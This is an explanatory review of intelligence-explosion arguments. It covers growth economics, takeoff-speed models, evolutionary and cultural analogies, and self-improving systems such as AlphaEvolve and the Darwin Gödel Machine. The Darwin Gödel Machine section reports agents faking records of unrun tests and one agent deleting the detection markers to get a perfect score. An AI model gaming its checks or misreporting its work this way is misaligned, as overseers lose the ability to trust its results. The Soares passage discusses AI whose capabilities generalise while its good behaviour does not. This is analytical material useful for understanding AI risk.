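The equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which may be a serious mistake for AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the equation implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI cannot yet do.

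### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much more work new ideas take than they used to. They treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one, so they could calculate productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that a rise in salaries wouldn't look like a rise in the number of researchers.

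"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research productivity in computer chips, crop yields, medical research, individual firms and the US economy as a whole. In these cases, research effort was rising while productivity was falling sharply. Keeping up Moore's law, for example, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

An explosion is possible even if ideas are getting harder to find. In the 43 years to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. In the Jones equation, that makes λ about five times as large as β. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 if λ is 1, so λ is about a third of β. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, but only computer chips would pass the test for hyperbolic growth.

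These data give the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values. If λ is 0.75, for example, 18 times as many researchers do only about nine times as much useful work, and duplication accounts for part of the fall in productivity. The value of λ matters if AI suddenly supplies millions of researchers, because they would all be working at the same time.

The reason ideas get harder to find also matters. Aghion, Jones and Jones discuss two possible reasons in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017. One is that each generation of people has more to learn before it can contribute anything new, which may not be a problem for an AI that can absorb far more of the literature. The other is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, as in Thorstad's fishing comparison, in which case AI faces the same difficulty. Estimates of β based on human researchers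 may therefore be too high for AI, though it is unclear by how much.

### When automation leads to singular growth

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, or singular growth, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Automating all production of goods leads to a Type I explosion if technology keeps improving. Machines make everything, including more machines, so output is proportional to capital. Suppose each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, people invest a fifth of output, and technology improves by 2 percent a year. If machines never wear out, the economy grows by nearly 9 percent a year. After 35 years, technology has doubled and the economy grows by about 15 percent a year. Such growth is extremely fast by historical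 standards, but the acceleration takes decades.

Automating research creates a stronger loop. Machines produce ideas, the ideas raise output, and people invest some of the output in more research machines. In a simple version, where machines do all the research and people make all the goods, output becomes infinite in finite time if β is below 1. The estimate for the US economy is about 3, which is too high to meet this condition.

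Growth can also be singular when machines do only some of the work. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose it is exactly 1, and machines do a fraction a of the tasks in making goods and a fraction b of the tasks in research. If output is proportional to A, growth is singular when

b > (1 − a)β

If machines do half of each kind of work, this again requires β to be below 1. If β is 3, they would have to do more than three-quarters of each. One step in the published proof was wrong, but the economist Phil Trammell later supplied a correct one.

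An elasticity of 1 may be too optimistic. If it is below 1, the remaining human tasks are weak links, and a shortage of people holds back everything else. Aghion and colleagues consider this the natural case, because with an elasticity above 1 their model explodes even without automation. The table gives the most that a fixed number of researchers could achieve with unlimited machines, if the elasticity is 1/2:

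| Share of research tasks that machines can do | Maximum research output, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |

The gains are large because people can leave the automated tasks and concentrate on the others. But if the share of tasks automated stays fixed below 100 percent, there is a limit to the gains, and growth cannot reach a singularity. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the limit keeps rising and the same number of people can sustain exponential growth indefinitely.

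A superintelligent AI might not make output explode if some physical tasks are essential and hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, but power plants, whose efficiency has a physical limit, have improved only modestly, and economic growth has not accelerated. They also describe how rapid innovation could undermine itself. If machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second, and each new product replaces the last almost immediately, companies earn nothing from the human step and stop paying for it.

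### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final journal version 2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an explosion in US economic data. He argued that the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace labour and other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production, and growth accelerates because information capital also helps to produce more of itself. If the elasticity is below 1, even very rapid progress in computing eventually makes little difference to the economy.

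In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth takes off after about 70 years. Capital eventually receives almost all the income, but total income rises so quickly that wages are growing by 200 percent a year in year 80.

Nordhaus then checked whether the economy was moving in this direction:

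| What Nordhaus tested | Result, with data to about 2015 |
|---|---|
| Is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1? | Ambiguous: it is close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes: by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | No: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
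| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, although the share of computers and similar equipment fell recently |
| Are official statistics missing a surge in productivity? | No: there is no broad acceleration outside information technology |

In a separate test, Nordhaus examined whether consumers since 1929 had spent a growing share of their money on the products that were improving fastest, which would raise overall growth. Across 89 categories of spending, those with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose share slightly, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percent a year.

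Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 percent of income, which would happen around 2100 if its share kept rising as it had since 2000. He concluded that the singularity was not near. His tests are good evidence that no explosion had started by 2015, but they are much weaker as a forecast, because extending a trend in a straight line assumes that it will not accelerate, which is the point in dispute.

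Capital's share of income is also an unreliable sign. In one of the simulations by Aghion and colleagues, the share of automated tasks approaches 100 percent while capital's share levels off at about a third. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on things that still need human labour.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators, which cover three of Nordhaus's tests and add measures such as interest rates and electricity generation. Its July 2026 update found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence, and six were neutral, including growth in output and productivity. The strong evidence came from capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were continuing long upward trends, which count as evidence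 under the lab's method even without acceleration. The lab dropped the test of capital relative to output because that ratio could fall in an explosion, as each machine would produce more.

Even a jump in productivity would not prove that new technology caused it. According to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. New technology could explain this, but so could companies cutting extra hours they had kept during the last downturn.

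### Christiano's slow takeoff

In a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast.

Even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. The latest doubling took about 19 years, and growth averaged less than 4 percent. Slow takeoff is compatible with an intelligence explosion, which Christiano thought very likely. If world output followed the hyperbolic curve with p = 2, a four-year doubling would be followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling. The takeoff would therefore count as slow, even though the curve would reach infinity four years after the four-year doubling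 ended.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because developers will probably build a slightly worse AI before they build an extremely capable one. The worse system would still be very valuable. For example, an AI that can do most of an engineer's work, with a person to correct its mistakes, could save companies a lot of money. Companies would have strong reasons to use it immediately, so weaker systems would already have accelerated the economy by the time a much better one arrived. Competition should also make sudden jumps less likely, because many groups would be looking for the same improvements.

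This argument assumes that companies can adopt AI quickly relative to how fast it improves. Many firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, but an AI developer can use a new system in its own research almost immediately. A system could also be of little use until it reaches some threshold of reliability, and then become useful for many tasks at once. In either case, AI research could accelerate sharply before the rest of the economy does.

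This possibility has become more important since 2018. AI companies already use their own systems for most of their coding, but as of July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that output growth was still close to its historical average. This is some evidence against the expectation that weaker AI would transform the wider economy first. World output has not yet doubled in four years, let alone in one year, so the takeoff could still be slow by Christiano's definition.

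### The compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured takeoff by what AI can do instead of by economic output. In this model, takeoff starts when AI could readily perform 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could perform all of them. The speed at which companies adopt AI therefore affects the length of takeoff only indirectly, by changing how much money and labour go into improving AI.

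The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute it takes to train an AI for each level of automation. Davidson's best guess for full automation was 10^36 operations, using the algorithms of 2020. For 20 percent automation he guessed about 10,000 times less. Developers can close this gap by spending more, using better chips or improving their algorithms. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Investors spend more on chips and on research into hardware and software.
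2. Larger training runs and better algorithms produce an AI that can perform more tasks.
3. The AI takes over some of the work in the economy, which raises output, and some of the work in research, which speeds up progress in chips and algorithms.
4. More money, better chips and better algorithms increase the effective compute for the next training run.

The research part of the model resembles the Jones equation in that research gets progressively harder and some effort is duplicated. As in the work of Aghion and colleagues, tasks that still need people hold back the others.

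If effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would take four years to close a 10,000-fold gap. In the model, growth speeds up during takeoff as investment rises and AI takes over more of the research. Assuming that AI reaches full automation by 2100, Davidson's overall estimate gave takeoff a 25 percent chance of taking less than a year, 50 percent less than three years and 80 percent less than ten. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year unless people deliberately slowed down.

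The result is especially sensitive to the size of the gap. If it is only 100-fold, closing it takes two years at tenfold growth a year, even without acceleration. The total compute needed for full automation has a less direct effect. A low total makes the takeoff start sooner, but it also suggests a small gap. Davidson did not think that existing AI could perform 20 percent of tasks, so if full automation needed only slightly more compute than developers already had, the gap could be no larger than that small difference. The length of the takeoff also depends on the returns to hardware and software research, the growth of investment and how much the tasks still done by humans limit progress.

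Davidson's estimate of the gap was largely guesswork. He drew on comparisons such as the differences between animal brains and how AI performance had improved with scale, but nobody had trained an AI that could perform every cognitive task. The model therefore relates the length of takeoff to the size of the gap but doesn't determine that size.

Davidson also assumed that training compute is the main guide to what AI can do. This has become less accurate since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason step by step. These models perform better when they spend more time on a problem, even without further training. Davidson allowed for a limited trade-off between the compute used to train a system and the compute used to run it, but progress in reasoning has made that trade-off more important. If the best systems need a lot of compute to run, AI could be able to automate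 a task well before it is cheap enough to do so everywhere.

### Explosive economic growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or roughly 30 percent a year. At that rate, output would double in a little over two and a half years, which is between the four-year and one-year doublings in Christiano's definition.

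They argue, in part, that AI would let investment increase the supply of labour. Doubling the number of factories and workers roughly doubles output, and the larger economy can also produce more ideas. In recent history, investment could add factories but not workers. If it can also add AI workers, a growing economy can keep increasing everything it needs to grow further, including research.

The AI workforce could also grow quickly. Suppose the equipment to run one AI worker costs as much as that worker earns in two years. Reinvesting all the earnings would then expand the workforce by 50 percent a year. This rate cannot last if wages fall or chip factories cannot keep up, but it shows why growth could be much faster than with human workers alone.

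Rapid automation could bring fast growth even without a lasting feedback loop. If AI raised output tenfold over ten years, the economy would grow by about 26 percent a year. If the same increase took 50 years, growth would be less than 5 percent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims and slow automation. They judged most of these unlikely to be decisive on their own. For example, regulation would have to be strict in most major economies, because a country that allowed rapid automation could gain a large advantage over the others. That makes a worldwide block difficult but not impossible. Governments have restricted other valuable technologies, such as nuclear power, and a technology that replaced most human labour could provoke much stronger opposition.

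In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can substitute broadly for human labour, but that high confidence was not justified. Human labour includes much more than cognitive work, since people also build things, move goods and care for one another. AI could automate its own research without substituting broadly for human labour, so an intelligence explosion would not necessarily bring explosive economic growth.

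## How far the comparison with evolution holds, 2012–2026

Economic models describe how research output depends on the number of researchers, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the researchers improve. Only genetic and cultural evolution have raised general intelligence before, so writers on both sides of the debate often refer to them.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

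In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave what became the standard conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require genes, so they can also apply to tools, songs or computer programs.

A small calculation shows why the combination is powerful. Suppose a programmer makes ten random variants of a program, whose scores are centered on the original's with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the ten scores about 1.5 points more than the original. If the best variant becomes the parent of the next ten, and this continues for ten rounds, the total gain from 100 variants is about 15 points. Making 100 variants of the original and keeping the best would gain only 2.5. If each new variant inherited just half of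 its parent's lead over the original, the total gain would level off at about 3 points. The calculation assumes that improvements stay equally easy to find, which may not be true of AI research.

Genetic mutations arise whether or not they are useful, but AI researchers make changes that they expect to work. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports signs of this in the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. Developers there often train a "parent" model further to make a "child". If they changed models at random, two children of the same parent would usually differ more from each other than from the parent, because each would have moved in its own direction. But siblings were on average more alike than parent and child, so developers tend to change models in the same direction. The comparison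 used descriptive labels, such as licence, language and task, so it is only weak evidence about changes in ability.

AI models also differ from animals in what they inherit. A child model starts with an exact copy of its parent's weights, the numbers that store what the parent has learned, whereas an animal's genes contain nothing its parents learned. However, leading developers often train a new flagship model from scratch. Such a model is more like a student than a biological child, because it inherits code, methods and data from earlier models, including text they have written.

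Selection depends on the choices of developers and users. For example, IBM's Granite 3.1 model had 18 direct descendants on Hugging Face, but only two of those had descendants of their own. A model can have many descendants because it is cheap or convenient, without being any better at AI research. In the Hugging Face data, models drifted from supporting many languages towards supporting only English, and their documentation became shorter. These changes may suit the people who make and use the models, but they are not gains in intelligence.

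AI research therefore meets Lewontin's conditions, at least loosely. This means that AI systems will adapt to whatever their developers select for, but not that they will improve at an accelerating rate.

### How fast culture changes

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, tested the common assumption that culture evolves faster than genes. He compared 573 rates of change in objects such as arrowheads, pots and houses with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. He measured them in darwins, a unit from biology:

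rate = ln(x₂/x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average size of some feature at the beginning and end of a period, and Δt is the length of the period in millions of years. The typical change depended heavily on that length:

| Length of period | Animal bodies | Human technologies |
|---|---|---|
| about one month | 1% | 1% |
| one year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Over a year, the typical cultural rate was about 1.5 times the biological one, and over 1,000 years it was nearly six times as high. Culture still changed faster when Perreault adjusted for the length of a generation, which he took to be 20 years for humans. He thought the data might understate the fastest changes, because archaeologists often can't distinguish a rapid change in customs from the arrival of a different people.

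Both kinds of evolution look slower when measured over longer periods, partly because changes often reverse. If potters make their pots thicker for ten years and thinner for the next ten, the change looks fast over a decade and disappears over two. Archaeologists tend to measure recent changes over shorter periods, so recent culture can appear to change faster than ancient culture even if the pace is the same. Perreault thinks this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration in the archaeological record. The same problem could affect charts like Kurzweil's, in which major events come closer together over time.

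A team led by Ben Lambert at Imperial College London reached a different result for modern culture in 2020. According to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), the team measured changes in American hit songs, nineteenth-century novels, articles in the *British Medical Journal* and cars sold in the United States. These changed about as fast as a dozen animal populations, including Darwin's finches and peppered moths. Songs and fashions varied a lot from year to year but tended to return to a slowly moving average.

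The animPopulations in the comparison evolved unusually fast. Scientific American reported that biologists had studied them in the hope of watching evolution happen, so their rates may be close to the upper limit for living things. Perreault objected that most of these animals have a generation time of about a year, and that the relevant comparison is with a species that lives as long as humans do. Armand Leroi, one of Lambert's co-authors, agreed that even the slowest cultural objects evolve faster than human biology, but he thought a year was also a reasonable generation time for pop songs, since a new song can inspire others within about a year.

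The team had no suitable data on computers, which Leroi expected to evolve much faster than animals. The computing needed to match the image-recognition system AlexNet has fallen by a factor of about three each year, which is 1.1 million darwins, or 50 times Perreault's typical cultural rate over one year. This isn't a fair comparison, because engineers were trying to reduce that number, whereas potters weren't trying to make pots as thick as possible. Perreault and Lambert measured change, which is not always improvement. Their results support the claim that culture can change faster than human genes, but they do not test Vinge's suggestion that thinking solves problems thousands of times faster than natural selection.

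### What caused the human jump

In his argument from hominids, Yudkowsky treated the rise of humans mainly as evidence about brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes much more of it to culture. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, he describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. Members of the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860–61, ran short of food and began eating a fern called nardoo, as the local Yandruwandha people did. They prepared it differently and grew weaker, and both leaders died. The explorers had brains as good as those of the Yandruwandha but lacked a preparation method that earlier generations had worked out.

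Other animals also learn habits from one another, but human culture is unusual because it is cumulative. People build on earlier inventions until they have techniques no one could invent alone. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) explains. If the ratchet effect explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, it supports the objection about culture that Yudkowsky raised against his own hominid argument.

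In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano gave another reason to be careful with the comparison. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on science or technology, so natural selection did not favour chimpanzees with more aptitude for them. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could therefore have gone unused for a long time. AI developers are already trying to build useful systems, so they should find such changes sooner, and their systems should improve in smaller steps.

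The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). A commenter replied that simple improvements to chimpanzees must have been possible, since humans evolved, and that what matters is whether AI developers would miss similar opportunities. They may have missed one for about two years. Language models could already work through problems step by step in 2022, but developers did not release models extensively trained to do so until late 2024. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since been more than twice as fast as for models without such training. The delay was tiny compared with evolution's, but long enough to produce a visible change of pace.

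In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, predicts a much larger jump, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects that some AI will begin to apply its abilities far outside the situations it was trained on, and will master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them. He models this on human evolution, in which people reached the Moon although natural selection had never favoured rocket engineers. He worries mainly that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations but its good behaviour would not.

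The jump Soares describes does not require recursive self-improvement. He notes that people easily outperform other animals even though they cannot redesign their own minds. He also lists the usual objections, including the possibility that culture gave humans their advantage and that AI cannot gain the same advantage over a world that already has culture. He does not try to answer them in that essay.

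### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope developed the objection about culture in detail in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that almost everything animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned.

Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, that is more than a billion adjustments, while natural selection makes one. If culture keeps one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. This estimate rests on a guess that one adjustment of a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. Perreault's much smaller ratio does not contradict this estimate, because people can learn a great deal without changing the size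 of their arrowheads.

According to Pope, AI training has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing into one large model that learns from humanity's accumulated writing, rather than training billions of separate systems, deleting everything they have learned and making one small change to the design. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from smaller models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing.

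Developers do lose some of their earlier investment when they train a new model from scratch. But each leading model uses much more computing than the last. If it uses five times as much, all the earlier models together account for only a quarter as much computing as the new one:

1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

Even reusing all the earlier training perfectly would therefore bring a modest gain, nothing like the one humans got from culture.

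Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI contributes to AI research, or if AI systems collect new training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the jump in human capabilities and easier to study in advance, because researchers can already experiment with early versions of both.

### Has AI already had its cultural jump?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that explaining a past event does not make it irrelevant. If it did, people would have to discard most arguments from history, since they usually understand something about the causes, which never apply exactly to a new case.

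Pope could reply that the loss of learning at death explains the human jump, so the jump is no longer surprising. But that explanation may be incomplete. Many animals learn from each other, so some knowledge already outlived the individual before humans existed. Something else must have made knowledge accumulate in humans, and nobody knows for certain whether that was language, larger groups, better brains or a combination.

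Culture can also change suddenly without any change in the brain. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes a mathematical model in which some inventions alter the conditions for later ones, for example by allowing the population to grow. The model can produce long quiet periods followed by bursts of invention, so a burst of new tools in the archaeological record is not good evidence that brains had just improved. This supports Henrich's view. It also weakens Pope's case for gradual progress, because it suggests that a species or an AI system that already has culture can still make sudden gains.

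The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more specific criticism in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He argues that progress through evolution or science has three parts: producing and passing on new ideas, selecting the good ones and building on the results. In his view, Pope explains only the first. Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense and then use it to find others.

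When Byrnes wrote this in January 2025, he thought public AI models could not do all three to any significant degree. AI systems have since proved major theorems, including one showing that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They can therefore produce and select new ideas in mathematics, where computers can check proofs. It is harder to judge ideas in fields without such a check, like military strategy or philosophy.

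The third part matters most for the comparison with culture. A model may learn something during a conversation, but its weights normally stay the same, so the lesson is lost unless someone saves it or uses it in later training. AI systems have inherited human culture through their training data, but their own discoveries are only beginning to accumulate. If developers make it much easier for these discoveries to accumulate, AI could have something like a second cultural jump. It would probably be smaller in relative terms than the human one, because AI starts with most of what people have written down, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

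### Three loops of improvement

The division of AI self-improvement by Genewein and colleagues into genetic, cultural (or "memetic") and cooperative loops makes it easier to see what such a jump would change:

| Loop | What AI improves | What the improvement does |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | code, model design and chips | raises the ability a system can get from given data and computing |
| Memetic | proofs, software tools, notes and training data | raises what a particular system can do now |
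| Cooperative | the division of work between agents | frees resources for more agents and further specialisation |

A better textbook can teach a student more, but it cannot give the next student a better memory. AI developers can improve both the training material and the system that learns from it. If a new design learns twice as much from the same material, the proofs and software tools that earlier systems produced may also become more useful. The genetic loop could therefore matter more for AI than it has for humans.

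The memetic loop has a practical advantage because existing systems can use a new proof or tool immediately, without anyone training a new model. Genewein and colleagues think this loop may already be running, since companies can train new models on results that earlier models produced after long reasoning. They also note that most past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models. So far, the genetic loop in AI has looked more like Hanson's picture of many small innovations than like a few large insights.

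All three loops need a way to tell good results from bad ones. If AI systems train on their own mistakes, or keep changes that only appear to help, the errors can accumulate too. Genewein and colleagues consider this evaluation problem one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

### The view that intelligence is social

Some researchers think the idea of an AI improving its own mind rests on a misunderstanding of where intelligence comes from. In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a brain is intelligent only as part of a body, an environment and a culture. He suggested that a human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. Most human ability, he argued, lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain would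 improve only one part of a much larger system.

Chollet added that civilisation already improves itself. Scientists train more and more new scientists and use computers to design better computers, but he judged that scientific progress has been roughly linear because each advance needs more effort than the last. That judgement depends on how one measures the importance of discoveries.

Chollet's argument is more convincing against a single brilliant AI working in isolation than against millions of AI researchers. Such a workforce could use the existing library, write new software and divide up the work, so it would have many of the social advantages he considers essential. His point about diminishing returns would still apply.

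In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) extend the social view by arguing that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their effect on the whole economy, so the accounting system could do more than the scribe. They expect the next explosion to come from large societies of people and AI agents.

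Part of their evidence comes from an earlier study, in which Evans, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that individual models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often reason by simulating a debate between perspectives that question and correct each other. Other models developed more of this behaviour when rewarded only for correct answers. Prompting models to reason this way also made them more accurate on hard problems.

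This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it does not show that AI needs a society of separate minds. A model that can debate with itself may need other minds less. Evans and colleagues also say little about how quickly a society of agents would improve. If its members can copy themselves and share results within minutes, intelligence could be entirely social and still increase very fast.

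### Programs that evolve programs

A few AI systems use evolution literally, by making changes to computer programs and keeping the ones that work best. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best known. It works as follows:

1. A person provides a starting program and an automatic test that gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from a database and shows them to a language model.
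3. The language model suggests changes that might improve the score.
4. The automatic test scores each new program, and the database keeps the promising ones, along with some variety so that the search does not get stuck.
5. The process repeats from step 2.

Selection works much as it does in nature, but the mutations come from a model trained on a large amount of code. Most random changes to a program would stop it from running, so informed changes save a lot of work.

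Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75 percent of the time and improved on it about 20 percent of the time. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources.

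AlphaEvolve made an important part of the software for training Gemini, Google's family of AI models, 23 percent faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Since Gemini models suggest AlphaEvolve's changes, this is a small case of recursive self-improvement. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent, and there is a limit to how fast each piece of software can run on a given chip.

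The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI presented in the same month, applies the method to an AI agent's own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the newer system tests its changes instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has it modify its own code and adds the result to the archive if it still works. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, but weaker ones are sometimes picked too, because they can lead to better descendants.

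After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20 to 50 percent on a set of real programming tasks and from 14 to 31 percent on another set. The agents had developed better tools for editing files and learned to compare several possible solutions. The gains were smaller when the researchers kept only the latest agent or prevented the agents from getting better at making modifications. Both results suggest that the evolutionary method itself contributed to the improvement.

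But the language model inside the agents never changed. The system could give it better tools and working habits, much as culture does for a human brain, but could not improve what the model had learned in training. Such a run will probably level off once the system has found most of the useful tools, unless developers supply a better model.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that an agent will produce good descendants. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a successor from later in 2025, judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This is closer to what an intelligence explosion would need, because the system selects for the ability to produce further improvements. It also takes more computation, because the system has to create descendants before it can test them.

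Selection can also reward cheating. Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote records of tests they had never run. When the researchers introduced a score to discourage this, one agent removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect the false records, and received a perfect score without solving the problem.

Most scientific questions have no automatic test. Google's AI co-scientist, which Genewein and colleagues cite for its work on new uses for existing drugs, instead runs tournaments in which AI models judge competing hypotheses. The winners then go through further rounds of revision. The search can run quickly without a laboratory, but a persuasive wrong hypothesis can keep winning until someone does the experiment.

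## Whether better software alone could sustain an explosion

The Darwin Gödel Machine could improve its tools but not the language model inside it. An AI able to do all the work of AI research could improve both, and each gain in algorithmic efficiency would let the same chips do more research. These gains would lead to a software intelligence explosion only if the amount of research grew faster than further improvements became harder to find.

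### The condition for acceleration

The condition comes from the Jones equation:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and λ and β again describe duplicated effort and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips with computing power C. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

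dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when p is above 1, that is, when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. The number of chips affects only the constant in front, so a company with more chips would make faster progress, but its progress would be no more likely to accelerate.

Each time A doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses β = 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a month:

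| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 months | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 months | 7.7 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. Even at r = 0.8, where progress keeps slowing, they take less than two years. So r below 1 rules out an explosion in this model but not a period of very fast progress.

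Progress can accelerate at different rates for the same value of r. If β is 1, an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, although economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the doublings take 15 months in total. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is again 1.2, but the total is 29 months.

### Estimates from past progress

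Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency every 8, r is 1.5. The estimate applies to an automated workforce only if λ and β stay the same when AI replaces people.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most came from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as its measure of effort:

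| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve certain logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson gave most weight to image recognition, which has the best data of the fields close to modern AI. The computing needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Even for image recognition, the 90 percent range for r is 0.8 to 2.4.

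Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate for two reasons. First, developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by giving them better tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. Second, software progress produces new abilities, which a measure of efficiency partly misses. Each could as much as double r, and they put its present value at roughly 1 to 4. There is a precedent for values this high in computing hardware, for which Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7, although that may be somewhat too high.

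Holding the number of chips fixed lowers the estimate again. In the past, researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. Each increase also made new easy discoveries possible, because nobody had yet designed algorithms for that much computing power. Neither would happen in a software intelligence explosion, so Eth and Davidson reduced their range to about 0.5 to 2. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if people did not prevent it, but that nobody could be confident either way.

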